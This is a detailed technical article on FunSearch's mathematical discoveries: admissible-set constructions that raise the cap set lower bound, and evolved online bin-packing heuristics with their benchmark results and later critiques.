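Two vectors from $A_0$ and one from $A_1$ or $A_2$ never sum to zero. The two from $A_0$ add up to a vector with at most two nonzero entries, and every vector in $A_1$ and $A_2$ has three or six. Three vectors that come one from each set never sum to zero either, though this takes a longer check. (The 236-point record in dimension 7 depends on the same property. In Holden's description it consists of these three sets, stacked as parallel layers of 112, 12 and 112 points.)

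An admissible set is a collection of vectors whose entries 0, 1 and 2 serve as labels for the three cap sets. It has to meet two conditions:

1. For any two of its vectors, each has a 0 in some position where the other doesn't.
2. For any three of its vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, or 0, 1 and 2, in some order.

The vectors (0,0,2), (0,2,0) and (2,0,0) form a small admissible set. Each has a 0 where another has a 2, and in every position the three entries are two 0s and a 2. The vectors (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1) fail the first condition because they contain no 0s.

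The large cap set is the union of the products formed by replacing each label in a vector with its cap set. The vector (0,0,2) becomes $A_0 \times A_0 \times A_2$, which has 12 × 12 × 112 = 16,128 vectors of length 18. The other two vectors also give 16,128 each, so the union has 48,384.

Suppose three different vectors in this union summed to zero. They can't all come from one product, because a product of cap sets is a cap set. If two come from one product and the third from another, the first condition gives a block of six entries where the two have label 0 and the third has label 1 or 2. In that block, two vectors from $A_0$ and one from $A_1$ or $A_2$ would have to sum to zero, which is impossible. If they come from three different products, the second condition gives a block where vectors with the three labels again can't sum to zero. The union is therefore a cap set, and the same argument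 works for any admissible set.

### Working out a bound

The example gives a valid cap set but a poor bound. The 18th root of 48,384 is about 1.82, well below the 2.1955 that the Hill cap gives by itself. The bound is low because each 0 contributes a factor of only 12 to the size of a product, while each 1 or 2 contributes 112.

Vectors with fewer 0s give larger products, but there may be fewer of them. By the first condition, an admissible set has at most one vector for each choice of nonzero positions. If all its vectors have length *n* and *w* nonzero entries, it has at most $\binom{n}{w}$ vectors. The notation I(*n*,*w*) stands for a set that reaches this maximum, and A(*n*,*w*) for one that may be partial. The cap set built from an I(*n*,*w*) has

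$$\binom{n}{w}\cdot 12^{\,n-w}\cdot 112^{\,w}$$

points.

An admissible set with a single 0 in each vector can be built for any length by putting the 0 in each position in turn, with 1s before it and 2s after it. For length 3 this gives (0,2,2), (1,0,2) and (1,1,0). The resulting cap set has $n \cdot 12 \cdot 112^{n-1}$ points, which is more than the $112^n$ of a plain product of Hill caps when $12n > 112$, so from length 10 onward. Hametner and Tyrrell prove that no cap set has the best possible rate by applying the same kind of admissible set to copies of an arbitrary cap set. If the admissible set is long enough, the result is always larger than the plain product of the copies.

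The record bounds come from two rounds of this construction. The first round uses a single-0 set of length *r* to replace $A_0$ with a cap set of $r \cdot 12 \cdot 112^{r-1}$ points in dimension 6*r*. It also replaces $A_1$ and $A_2$ with products of *r* copies of themselves, which have $112^r$ points each. The three new sets satisfy the same conditions as the old ones. For *r* = 6, the set with label 0 is 64% as large as each of the other two, instead of 11%, so each 0 in the second round reduces the number of points much less.

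Tyrrell's bound from an I(11,7) shows the whole calculation. With *r* = 6, the second round gives

$$\binom{11}{7}\cdot\left(6\cdot 12\cdot 112^5\right)^4\cdot\left(112^6\right)^7 \approx 10^{137}$$

points in dimension 6 × 6 × 11 = 396. The 396th root of this number is 2.21798, which is a lower bound on *C*.

*X-evolve* states the size formula for partial sets as well, with the number of vectors *s* in place of the binomial coefficient. Collecting the powers of 112 then gives

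$$C \ge 112^{1/6}\cdot\left(s\left(\tfrac{3r}{28}\right)^{n-w}\right)^{1/(6rn)}.$$

The first factor is the growth rate from the Hill cap alone, and the second is the gain from the admissible set, which is only about 1.0102 in Tyrrell's example.

| Lower bound on *C* | Admissible set | Vectors found | Vectors possible | Dimension of the cap set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2101 | I(90,89) | 90 | 90 | 13,500 | Calderbank and Fishburn, 1994 |
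| 2.2173 | I(10,5) | 252 | 252 | 480 | Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | I(11,7) | 330 | 330 | 396 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| 2.2184 | I(12,7) | 792 | 792 | 504 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2194 | I(15,10) | 3,003 | 3,003 | 450 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2200 | A(21,15) | 43,596 | 54,264 | 504 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2202 | A(24,17) | 237,984 | 346,104 | 576 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2203 | A(27,19) | 1,270,863 | 2,220,075 | 648 | *X-evolve*, 2025 |

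The bounds in the table are rounded down, except for the 2.21798 from I(11,7), which is rounded up to 2.2180. The last five dimensions are calculated from the formula with the best choice of *r*. Tyrrell reached a slightly higher final figure, 2.21802, by joining many copies of I(11,7) into a much longer admissible set, which raised the dimension to 56,232.

With these three cap sets, the method can't give a lower bound above $124^{1/6}$, or about 2.2331, because even with one vector for every possible choice of nonzero positions, the products could have at most $(12+112)^n$ points in total, in dimension 6*n*. Tyrrell conjectures that an I(*n*,*w*) exists for every length and weight, which would bring the bound arbitrarily close to this limit.

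### Finding an I(12,7)

A full-size admissible set has exactly one vector for each possible set of nonzero positions, so the first condition holds automatically. Constructing one then means choosing 1 or 2 for each nonzero entry, which takes 2,310 choices for an I(11,7) and 5,544 for an I(12,7).

Tyrrell, on a summer project at Oxford, searched for admissible sets with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. The solver didn't finish in a reasonable time, so he narrowed the search with extra rules, chosen with "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". One rule required the first two nonzero entries of every vector to be different. Some combinations of rules made the problem impossible to satisfy, and others left the search too slow. He found I(11,7) this way but didn't expect further computer searches for admissible sets to raise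 the bound significantly.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues adapted their cap set skeleton to rank only vectors of the right weight and add each one that keeps the set admissible. Three of five runs found all 792 vectors of an I(12,7), which raised the bound to 2.2184. The other two runs found incomplete sets that also beat Tyrrell's bound, which requires about 720 vectors by the formula.

### How people found the symmetry

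Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code of the successful priority function to understand how it worked, and had FunSearch evolve it further to make it easier to read. They changed the score to the size of the set minus a millionth of a point for each excluded vector that ranked above at least one member of the set. They reasoned that a function is easier to understand if it describes the set closely and relies less on the skeleton to filter out invalid vectors. There are 531,441 vectors of length 12, so the total penalty is always less than one point and a smaller set can never outscore a larger one.

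The new function had nine conditions, compared with four in the first, but it followed a clearer pattern. It goes through the 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, and uses each position number only through its remainder on division by 4. When it compares entries, it looks four places back and sometimes eight, wrapping around from the start of the vector to the end. Since 12 is three times 4, a third step of four places returns to the original position. The function therefore treats the positions as four separate groups, {0,4,8}, {1,5,9}, {2,6,10} and {3,7,11}. Rotating the three entries within a group doesn't change a vector's priority.

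(The remainders and the steps of four already appear in the first function. It's hard to say how much the extra round of evolution helped, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that it made the pattern easier to notice.)

A symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton could accept a vector and then reject one of its rotations. The researchers checked the 792 vectors and found that every rotation within a group left the set unchanged. They called admissible sets with this property symmetric. The small example above is also symmetric, since rotating (0,0,2) gives the other two vectors.

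Next, they guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for other lengths divisible by 3, and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. The new skeleton describes each group of three entries by one of seven patterns (000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 or 222) and fills in the rotations. The search soon found symmetric sets of lengths 3, 6, 9 and 12 for every weight. They then moved on to longer vectors and found the full set I(15,10) and the partial sets A(21,15) and A(24,17). They also used I(15,10) as the test problem for their experiments on FunSearch's components.

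Requiring symmetry makes the search much smaller. A general I(15,10) involves 30,030 choices between 1 and 2. In a symmetric one, 101 vectors generate all 3,003 by rotation, which leaves 455 choices. For length 24, the original skeleton would have to list about 282 billion vectors before starting, while the new one goes through 5.8 million combinations of patterns.

Most of the improvement came from the searches for symmetric sets, which raised the bound by 0.0018, compared with 0.0004 from the I(12,7) set. Further gains may be possible, because the A(24,17) set lacks 108,120 of the possible vectors, and a full set would give a bound of 2.2217. It's unclear whether the vectors are missing because of the symmetry requirement, because the search failed to find them, or because no full set exists.

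Few admissible sets are symmetric. An admissible set stays admissible when the 1s and 2s are swapped in one position of every vector, so each I(12,7) belongs to a family of $2^{12}$ = 4,096 sets related by such swaps. For a given grouping of the positions, at most 16 of them can be symmetric, because the swaps must be made in all three positions of a group or in none. This is at most 0.4% of the family, which agrees with the "less than 1%" that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report.

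All three successful runs nevertheless found a symmetric I(12,7). Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that symmetric sets take less information to specify, which suits a search that favors short programs, and that a model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits. Both explanations are plausible, but three runs are too few to distinguish them. Simple loops over the positions would tend to produce regular sets whoever wrote the loops.

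### The comparison with a SAT solver

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried to find the same admissible sets with CP-SAT, a publicly available solver. For each set, they picked ten true-or-false variables and fixed them in all $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible ways, then ran the solver separately on each case for at least 50 hours. They did this both without extra constraints and with the three sets of rules that Tyrrell had devised, and reported the best result from the three.

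| Method | I(9,5) | I(10,6) | I(11,7) | I(12,7) | I(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver, no extra constraints | found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| FunSearch, no extra constraints | found | found | found | found | not found |
| SAT solver, Tyrrell's constraints | found | found | found | not found | not found |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | found | found | found | found | found |

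FunSearch clearly did better than the solver when neither method had extra constraints, which is the fairest comparison. The solver had at least 51,200 hours of computing time for each set, whereas a FunSearch run of two million programs takes about 7,700 hours of evaluator time, plus time on the chips that run the language model. But the solver may have duplicated some work. If the ten variables were entries of the vectors, exchanging 1s and 2s turns many of the 1,024 cases into one another.

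The comparison is less even with extra constraints. Tyrrell had tuned his rules to I(10,6), I(11,6) and I(11,7), and there may be no I(12,7) or I(15,10) that satisfies them, so the solver may have spent its 50 hours looking for something that doesn't exist. FunSearch's restriction came from a known I(12,7), so its search space was certain to contain at least that set.

The comparison doesn't include a SAT solver restricted to symmetric sets. This restriction leaves 455 choices for I(15,10), fewer than the 630 for I(9,5), which the solver found without the restriction. The number of choices is only a rough guide to difficulty, but a restricted solver might well have found I(15,10) too. FunSearch's success with I(15,10) is therefore better evidence for the value of the symmetry than for FunSearch as a search method.

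But the symmetry came from a FunSearch program. A solver with no preference for regular solutions would rarely return a symmetric set, and its output would be a list of vectors, without code from which researchers could learn what to look for.

### How large the improvement was

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the new bound "the largest improvement to the lower bound in the last 20 years". FunSearch raised the bound by 0.0022, about three and a half times as much as Tyrrell's 0.0006, the only other improvement since Edel's. Edel's 2004 paper, published 19 years before FunSearch, raised it by 0.0072, so the claim holds only if the 20 years start after that paper.

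Raising the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 closes about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound of 2.756. In dimension 1,000, the higher growth rate means about 2.7 times as many points, but the lower and upper bounds still differ by a factor with 94 digits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that their bound is far from the upper one.

It is fairer to judge FunSearch's result against 2.2331, the highest bound that any admissible set could give with these three cap sets. FunSearch closed about 15% of the gap between the previous bound and this limit. This is a solid advance within an existing method, and more than Tyrrell had expected from computer search.

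### Later bounds

*X-evolve* raised the bound to 2.2203 in August 2025 with a partial A(27,19). In this system, the language model marks parts of each program as adjustable, and a separate search tries combinations of settings without calling the model again. The search for A(27,19) used FunSearch's symmetry. *X-evolve* also found 43,650 vectors for A(21,15), 54 more than FunSearch found.

The gains shrink as the vectors get longer, and *X-evolve* suggests that further progress this way may become harder. One reason is that the searches find a smaller share of the possible vectors each time: 80% for A(21,15), 69% for A(24,17) and 57% for A(27,19). A full A(27,19) would give a bound of 2.2222, so longer vectors could still raise the bound if a search can fill the sets.

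The highest lower bound is now 2.2292, which Lu proves in a November 2026 preprint using a different construction. Lu also mentions that Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175. The admissible-set method requires every piece to be a cap set, whereas Lu allows seven-dimensional pieces that contain lines and controls how the pieces combine so that the finished set has no lines.

Each position in Lu's construction has one of two colors, marked or ordinary. Two marked pieces and one ordinary piece can never sum to zero, much like two 0s and a 1 in an admissible set. The permitted color patterns come from a family of 352 subsets of a 14-element set, which Paul Erdős and four coauthors constructed for another problem. Lu then nests the construction inside itself repeatedly. Any lower bound on *C* improves the count of points, which gives a better starting bound for the next round. The first round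 gives a bound of 2.2288, and nine rounds raise it to 2.2292.

This is 0.0090 above FunSearch's bound, an improvement about four times as large as FunSearch's own, and it doesn't use FunSearch's admissible sets. It is still below the old method's ceiling of 2.2331. The proof depends on a long computer enumeration in a recent single-author preprint, so the figure is provisional until other mathematicians check it.

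## The bin-packing heuristics and their scores

In bin packing, FunSearch started from best fit, a good human rule, and had to improve on it.

### What the search could change

The skeleton puts each item in the bin that the priority function scores highest. Its list of bins includes unused ones, and if several bins tie, it picks the first. The function receives only the item's size and the space remaining in each bin that can fit it.

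The starting function gives an unused bin the lowest number because it has the most room, so the skeleton opens one only when no used bin has room for the item. A blank function would give every bin the same number, so the skeleton would always take the first bin with room, which is another standard rule, first fit.

The function gets no record of earlier items, unlike some rules from earlier genetic programming, and no information about later ones. It can give an unused bin the highest number even when a used bin has room for the item. First fit and best fit never do this, but the best evolved rule for one of the two kinds of test data gains its advantage by doing so.

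### Two kinds of test data

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved separate rules for two families of simulated data:

| | OR data | Weibull data |
|---|---|---|
| Item sizes | 20 to 100, all equally likely | 1 to 100, mostly medium |
| Bin size | 150 | 100 |
| Training | 20 lists of 120 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Validation | 20 lists of 250 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Test | 20 lists each of 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items | 5 lists of 5,000, 5 of 10,000 and 1 of 100,000 |

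The evaluator scored programs on the training lists during the search. The researchers then used the validation lists to choose among the evolved rules, and the test lists to measure the chosen one.

The OR test lists, OR1 to OR4, come from the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems that dates from 1990. The researchers generated their own training and validation lists with the same range of sizes, so the search did not use the public lists.

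The Weibull distribution is a standard statistical curve that, with the settings used here (scale 45, shape 3), has a single hump and an average of about 40. Roughly two thirds of the items are between 25 and 55. The researchers rounded the sizes to whole numbers and capped them at 100. They chose this distribution because it resembles the item sizes in many real scheduling problems.

In both families, the test items follow the same distribution as the training items, so the tests measure how well a rule handles new lists of the same kind, including much longer ones. The evolved rules have an advantage over first fit and best fit, which are not tuned to either distribution.

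### What the excess measures

The scores in the paper are percentages of excess bins over the L2 lower bound, which Silvano Martello and Paolo Toth published in 1990. It starts from the fact that two items larger than half a bin can never share one. For bins of size *c*, choose a threshold *α* of at most *c*/2 and ignore all items smaller than *α*. The remaining items need at least

$$L(\alpha) = N + \max\left(0,\ \left\lceil \frac{S - F}{c} \right\rceil\right)$$

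bins. Here *N* is the number of items larger than *c*/2, and *S* is the total size of the items from *α* to *c*/2. *F* is the free space next to the large items, leaving out any item larger than *c* − *α*, because nothing of size *α* or more fits beside it. L2 is the highest value of *L*(*α*) over all thresholds.

Suppose bins have size 10 and the items have sizes 8, 8 and 3. The items add up to 19, so by total size alone they would fit in two bins. With *α* = 3, each 8 needs its own bin and the 3 needs another, so L2 gives the correct answer of three.

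The refinement makes almost no difference for the paper's data. In the OR data, 100 items have an average total size of 6,000 and so need at least 40 bins, while only about 31 of them are larger than half a bin. The Weibull data are similar. The bound is therefore practically the items' total size divided by the bin size, rounded up, and the excess measures empty space. Best fit's 4.94% excess on OR4 means that, on average, about 7 of the 150 units in each bin are empty.

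The true offline optimum may be higher than the bound, so the excess can overstate how much a better rule could save.

### The results

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report these figures for the test lists. The last column is calculated from them.

| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch | Share of best fit's excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% | 9% |
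| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% | 31% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% | 42% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% | 50% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% | 83% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% | 92% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% | 99% |

The evolved rules did better than both standard rules on every set, but by very different margins. On OR1 the evolved rule saves about a quarter of a bin per list, or five bins out of nearly a thousand across all 20 lists. On OR4 it removes half of the excess, which reduces the total number of bins by 2.4%.

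The most striking result is on the longest Weibull list, where an excess of 0.03% leaves an average of 0.03 units empty in a bin of 100. Since all sizes are whole numbers, at least 96% of the bins must be full. Even a rule that knew all the items in advance could save at most another 0.03% on this list. The result comes from a single list, but random variation between lists is unlikely to explain such a large gap with best fit. On Weibull lists of the same three lengths, *X-evolve* reports 3.88%, 3.82% and 3.75% for best fit, all close to the figures above.

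### Ten repeated runs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the Weibull search ten times, because a single run might have been lucky, and tested each resulting rule on the lists of 10,000 items. The average excess was 0.44%, plus or minus 0.11%, and all ten rules beat both first fit and best fit. The 0.32% in the main table is somewhat better than this average, but even the average is almost nine tenths lower than best fit's excess.

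The researchers excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because the training lists had only 5,000 items and such functions might have failed on longer lists.

This is a far higher success rate than in the eight-dimensional cap set search, where only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points, but the two targets aren't equally hard. A bin-packing run starts level with best fit and succeeds if it finds any improvement that carries over to new lists, whereas a cap set run starts at about half the old record. The supplement reports no repeated runs for the OR data, where the advantage was smaller.

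### The best rule for the OR data

The best OR rule is a list of if-statements. It looks only at the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in:

| Space left | Priority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | first choice |
| 3 | 3 | second choice |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | third choice |
| 6 or 7 | 1 | fourth choice |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 | never chosen |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | chosen if there is no tight fit |

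An unused bin is always available, and it would have at least 50 units left because no item is larger than 100. Its priority is therefore always 0.99, higher than that of any bin in the 8-to-21 range. The published function has six branches for this range, and Herrmann and Pallez (2025) point out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that five of them are useless.

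Suppose a bin has 60 units left and the next item is 45. Best fit puts the item in this bin unless another would have less space left over. That leaves 15 units, a tenth of the bin, which stay empty because no later item is smaller than 20. Under the evolved rule, the partly filled bin has a priority of 0.97 and an unused bin has 0.99, so if these are the only choices, the item goes into the unused bin. If the item is 55 instead, the partly filled bin would have only 5 units left, so its priority is 2 and the item goes there.

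This can save a bin when, for example, the items are 90, 45, 60 and 100, in that order. Best fit puts the 45 with the 90, which leaves no room for the 60, so the 60 goes in a second bin and the 100 needs a third. The evolved rule puts the 90 and the 45 in separate bins. The 60 then fills the first bin exactly, and the 100 fits in the second with 5 units left over.

But opening a new bin early helps only if suitable items arrive later. If the list had ended after the 45, best fit would have used one bin and the evolved rule two.

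The published specification doesn't include the range of item sizes. The cutoffs at 7 and 21 fit the data because programs with suitable cutoffs packed the training lists into fewer bins. The upper cutoff is slightly stricter than necessary, since an item of 20 could still fill a gap of 20 or 21. Such items are rare, so avoiding these gaps is sensible.

### The general strategy and two shorter rules

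Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the same general strategy in several of the evolved rules. An item goes into the fullest bin that can hold it only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise, it typically goes into a bin that would have more space left. This avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

Two shorter OR rules follow this strategy with formulas instead of a list of cases. The one shown in the paper's main text first gives each bin a score, which is lower the more space the bin has left. It then multiplies the fullest bin's score by the item size and subtracts from the result the fourth power of the gap the item would leave. The amount subtracted rises from 625 for a gap of 5 to 50,625 for a gap of 15, so a loose fit lowers the score much more than a tight one.

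The other rule appears only in the supplement and has two lines of calculation. The first computes a penalty that is low for a tight fit. The second replaces every penalty above the item size with 0.56 times the item size, so bins with plenty of room get a lower penalty than those with an awkward gap.

The table below compares how the rules choose between a bin with 60 units left and an unused bin. The entries come from working through the code.

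| Rule | Item sizes that go into the old bin | Item sizes that go into a new bin |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 20 to 60 | none |
| Best OR rule | 20 to 38 and 53 to 60 | 39 to 52 |
| Rule in the supplement | 20 to 38 and 50 to 60 | 39 to 49 |
| Rule in the main text | 48 to 60 | 20 to 47 |

The best OR rule and the supplement's rule make nearly the same choices, although their code looks very different. When there are more bins, the main text's rule has a flaw. It applies the gap penalty only to the fullest bin, so the second-fullest bin can get the item even when the gap there would be worse. For example, if two bins have 60 and 62 units left, the rule puts an item of 45 into the second and leaves 17 units that no later item can fill.

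This flaw may help explain the results in *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), which ran both rules on the four OR sets. The best OR rule beat the main text's rule on OR2, OR3 and OR4 and lost narrowly on OR1.

### Why the gain grows with the number of items

Converting the percentages into bins makes the pattern clearer. The figures below are estimates based on the average item size.

| Items in the list | Lower bound in bins | Extra bins, best fit | Extra bins, FunSearch |
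|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (OR1) | 48 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 250 (OR2) | 100 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 500 (OR3) | 200 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 (OR4) | 400 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 5,000 (Weibull) | 2,010 | 80 | 14 |
| 10,000 (Weibull) | 4,020 | 157 | 13 |
| 100,000 (Weibull) | 40,180 | 1,520 | 12 |

Best fit keeps leaving unfillable gaps as it works through a list, so its extra bins increase almost in proportion to the number of items. On the Weibull data, the evolved rule needs about a dozen extra bins whatever the length of the list. Most of its wasted space is probably in gaps that suitable items could have filled if the list had continued. The amount of this space stays roughly constant, so it shrinks as a percentage when the list gets longer.

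The OR rule reduces the number of permanent gaps but doesn't eliminate them, because it accepts any gap of up to 7 units. The number of extra bins it uses therefore still grows with the length of the list, though more slowly than with best fit.

The bin with 60 units left shows why the rule needs a long list to work well. Only 8 of the 81 possible item sizes, those from 53 to 60, would close it with a gap of 7 or less. About one item in ten is in that range, and it may go into another bin. A list of 1,000 items leaves plenty of time for one to arrive, but in a short list many bins never get their closing item, and the space in them is also wasted.

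Herrmann and Pallez propose much the same explanation, and their measurements support it. On random lists with fewer than 90 items, the best OR rule did worse on average than best fit. At 500 items, it used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit, close to the 2.1% calculated from the published OR3 figures.

The lists in OR1 and the training set all have 120 items, and are therefore not far above the break-even point. If the training lists behaved like OR1, the best rule's lead over best fit was only about five bins across all 20 lists. The validation lists had 250 items and gave a clearer signal. On OR2, whose lists are the same length, the lead was about 37 bins.

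### Readability and practical use

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, meaning easier to understand than a list of numbers. That comparison makes sense for cap sets, where the alternative is a list of vectors. For bin packing, the natural comparison is with first fit and best fit, which each take one sentence to explain.

The best OR rule comes fairly close to this standard. Because an unused bin is always available, its eleven cases reduce to two. The rule uses a bin if at most 7 units would be left, and otherwise takes the first bin that would have at least 22 left.

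The best Weibull rule is much harder to explain, although it has only a few lines. It gives positive numbers to bins that the item would fill exactly and negative numbers to the rest. It then subtracts the previous bin's number from each bin's number, so a bin's priority depends on its neighbor in the list. It is unclear from the code why this subtraction should produce good packings.

The researchers also argue that code is easier to deploy than a neural network, which typically needs special hardware and is hard to check against a specification. This holds for the OR rule, which needs only a subtraction and a few comparisons for each bin. They suggest applying the method to job scheduling in computing clusters and expect automatically tailored algorithms to become common practice soon.

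The paper doesn't test the rules on real jobs, however, and its experiments give little evidence of how the rules would handle other kinds of items. The OR rule's cutoffs suit bins of 150 and items no smaller than 20. If the smallest items were 5 units, they could fill a gap of 15, and the rule would open new bins unnecessarily. A company could run FunSearch again on its own data, which is what the researchers mean by tailoring, but it would need to know that future items will resemble past ones.

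## Later tests of the bin-packing heuristics

The original tests used new lists of the same kind as the training data. In January 2025, Sim and colleagues ran the published rules on many other kinds of data. In a study published in October 2025 and revised in June 2026, Herrmann and Pallez analyzed the rules line by line and used their findings to build a simpler one. Their analysis also helps to explain the benchmark results.

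### Simplifying the OR rule

Herrmann and Pallez tested whether the best OR rule can be reduced to two cutoffs, using best fit for gaps of up to 7 units and first fit for gaps above 21. For gaps of up to 7, their smoothed version always picks the fullest bin, while the published rule treats some gaps alike, such as 4 and 5. On 1,000 random lists of 500 items, the two versions used the same number of bins 68.8% of the time and never differed by more than one bin. Both saved an average of 2.0% over best fit, so the two cutoffs account for nearly all of the published rule's benefit.

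### What the Weibull rule does

Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to work out what the Weibull rule does. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* of its 100 units free, the rule computes

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(b-100)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}.$$

For most item sizes, this number is high for a nearly full bin and low for an empty one. The code then keeps it positive for an exact fit and makes it negative for any other bin. If the code stopped there, it would place an item in a bin it fit exactly if there was one, and otherwise open a new bin, because an unused bin would have the negative number closest to zero.

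Only the last line, which subtracts the previous bin's number from each bin's number, lets the rule reuse partly filled bins. Suppose an item of 40 arrives and two used bins have room for it, one with 45 units free and one with 70. Working through the code by hand gives these results:

| Order of the bins | Numbers before subtraction | Final priorities | The item goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 free, 70 free, unused | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | the bin with 70 free |
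| 70 free, 45 free, unused | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | the unused bin |

The bins are the same in both cases and only their order differs. The subtraction favors a bin that comes after a fuller one.

Herrmann and Pallez ran the Weibull rule on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of worst fit, which puts the item in the emptiest used bin. When both rules reused a bin, they mostly picked the same one. But the Weibull rule often opened a new bin where worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20 units. The researchers summarize the rule as using an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest used bin if more than 20 units would remain, and otherwise a new bin. They add that the rule departs noticeably from this summary. The second row of the table is an example, since under the summary, the item would go in the bin with 70 free.

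The cutoff of about 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez say they had to study the rule as they would a black box, and they conclude that it is therefore not interpretable. By their definition, which comes from earlier machine-learning research, a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. They say that someone reading the Weibull rule's code could not have predicted that it would beat best fit, though they found the OR rule relatively easy to interpret.

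Romera-Paredes and colleagues set a lower standard, comparing their programs only with lists of numbers, so the dispute is partly about terminology. But they also expect experts to learn from the programs and use what they learn to improve the search, as they themselves did with the symmetric admissible sets. It's hard to see how anyone could do that from the Weibull code alone.

### A replacement with two cutoffs

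Herrmann and Pallez saw the same principle at work in both rules: accept a tight fit, and otherwise leave enough room for later items. They turned it into a rule with two adjustable cutoffs, *a* and *b*, which they call ab-FirstFit. In slightly rewritten form, the priority of a bin is:

```python
def priority(item, space):    # space: free units before packing
    gap = space - item        # free units after packing
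    if gap <= a:
        return capacity - space + 1   # tight fit: fullest bin first
    if gap < b:
        return -2                     # awkward gap: avoid
    return 1                          # plenty of room: first such bin
```

A used bin with a tight fit always scores at least 2, so it is chosen first. Bins with plenty of room all score 1, and if there is no tight fit, the skeleton picks the earliest of them. This is the first unused bin if no used bin has plenty of room.

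A variant called ab-WorstFit differs in the last step, where it chooses the emptiest used bin that would have more than *b* units left and opens a new bin only if no such bin exists. It did best on the Weibull data. The percentages below are average reductions in the number of bins used.

| Data | Replacement rule | *a* | *b* | Saving over best fit | Saving over FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
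| OR | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% |

On the OR data, ab-FirstFit's cutoffs are stricter than FunSearch's at both ends. When a bin has 60 units free, FunSearch's rule accepts an item of 53, which leaves 7 units, but ab-FirstFit does not. The 0.71% saving is about one and a half bins per list if the test lists again had 500 items.

ab-WorstFit's lead on the Weibull data is small because FunSearch's rule was already very close to the lower bound. Herrmann and Pallez also report that ab-WorstFit needs far fewer items than FunSearch's rule to reach this level of performance.

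They chose the cutoffs by trying many combinations on random lists from each distribution. Several combinations did about equally well, so the exact values aren't critical. All the experiments together took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch searched through a million programs. However, the researchers started from FunSearch's rules, and they acknowledge that knowing a better heuristic than best fit existed may have helped them find one.

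They also point out a weakness in the replacement. With the OR cutoffs, a long stream of items of size 1 would fill each bin to only 126 of its 150 units. The next item would leave a gap of 23, so the rule would open a new bin instead. It would end up using 19% more bins than best fit, which would waste no space.

### A benchmark on 6,064 lists

Sim and colleagues tested how well the evolved rules work on data they had not been evolved for. They collected 12 public data sets containing 6,064 lists. The largest set has 3,840 randomly generated lists, and another has 29 lists of a million items each, with sizes drawn from Weibull distributions. Bin sizes range from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the sets were compiled for the offline problem, with items in an order that revealed the best packing, so the team shuffled those lists first.

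They compared five evolved rules with five human ones: first fit, best fit, worst fit, almost worst fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first) and next fit (which keeps only one bin open). Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which presents a similar system and uses five Weibull lists of 5,000 items for the search. Of these two, EoH came from a search that evolved a description in words alongside the code, and EoC from one that evolved only code.

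| Evolved rule | Training data | Result on the 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, best OR rule | OR | second overall, no outright win |
| FunSearch, OR rule in the main text | OR | best on one set, low overall |
| FunSearch, Weibull rule | Weibull | last on every set |
| EoC | Weibull | fourth overall, best on the Weibull set |
| EoH | Weibull | no win on any set, never last |

Best fit came first overall and had the lowest average excess, alone or tied, on 10 of the 12 sets. In the median set, it matched or beat every other rule on 92% of the lists. Its average excess across the benchmark was 5.85%. FunSearch's Weibull rule had an average excess of 113.21%, which means it used, on average, more than twice as many bins as the lower bound.

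The code shows how the Weibull rule can fail so badly. Suppose every item has size 10 and the bins hold 100. A hand calculation shows that a bin with two items has a priority of 0, while the next unused bin has 0.4. Every bin therefore ends up with two items instead of ten, and the rule uses five times as many bins as it should. The formula happens to work well for the medium-sized items in the training data, but nothing in it ensures that it will for small ones.

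The best OR rule fails less severely. With items of size 10 and bins of 150, it stops filling a bin at 120 units because the next item would leave a gap of 20, which the rule avoids. As a result, it uses 25% more bins than necessary.

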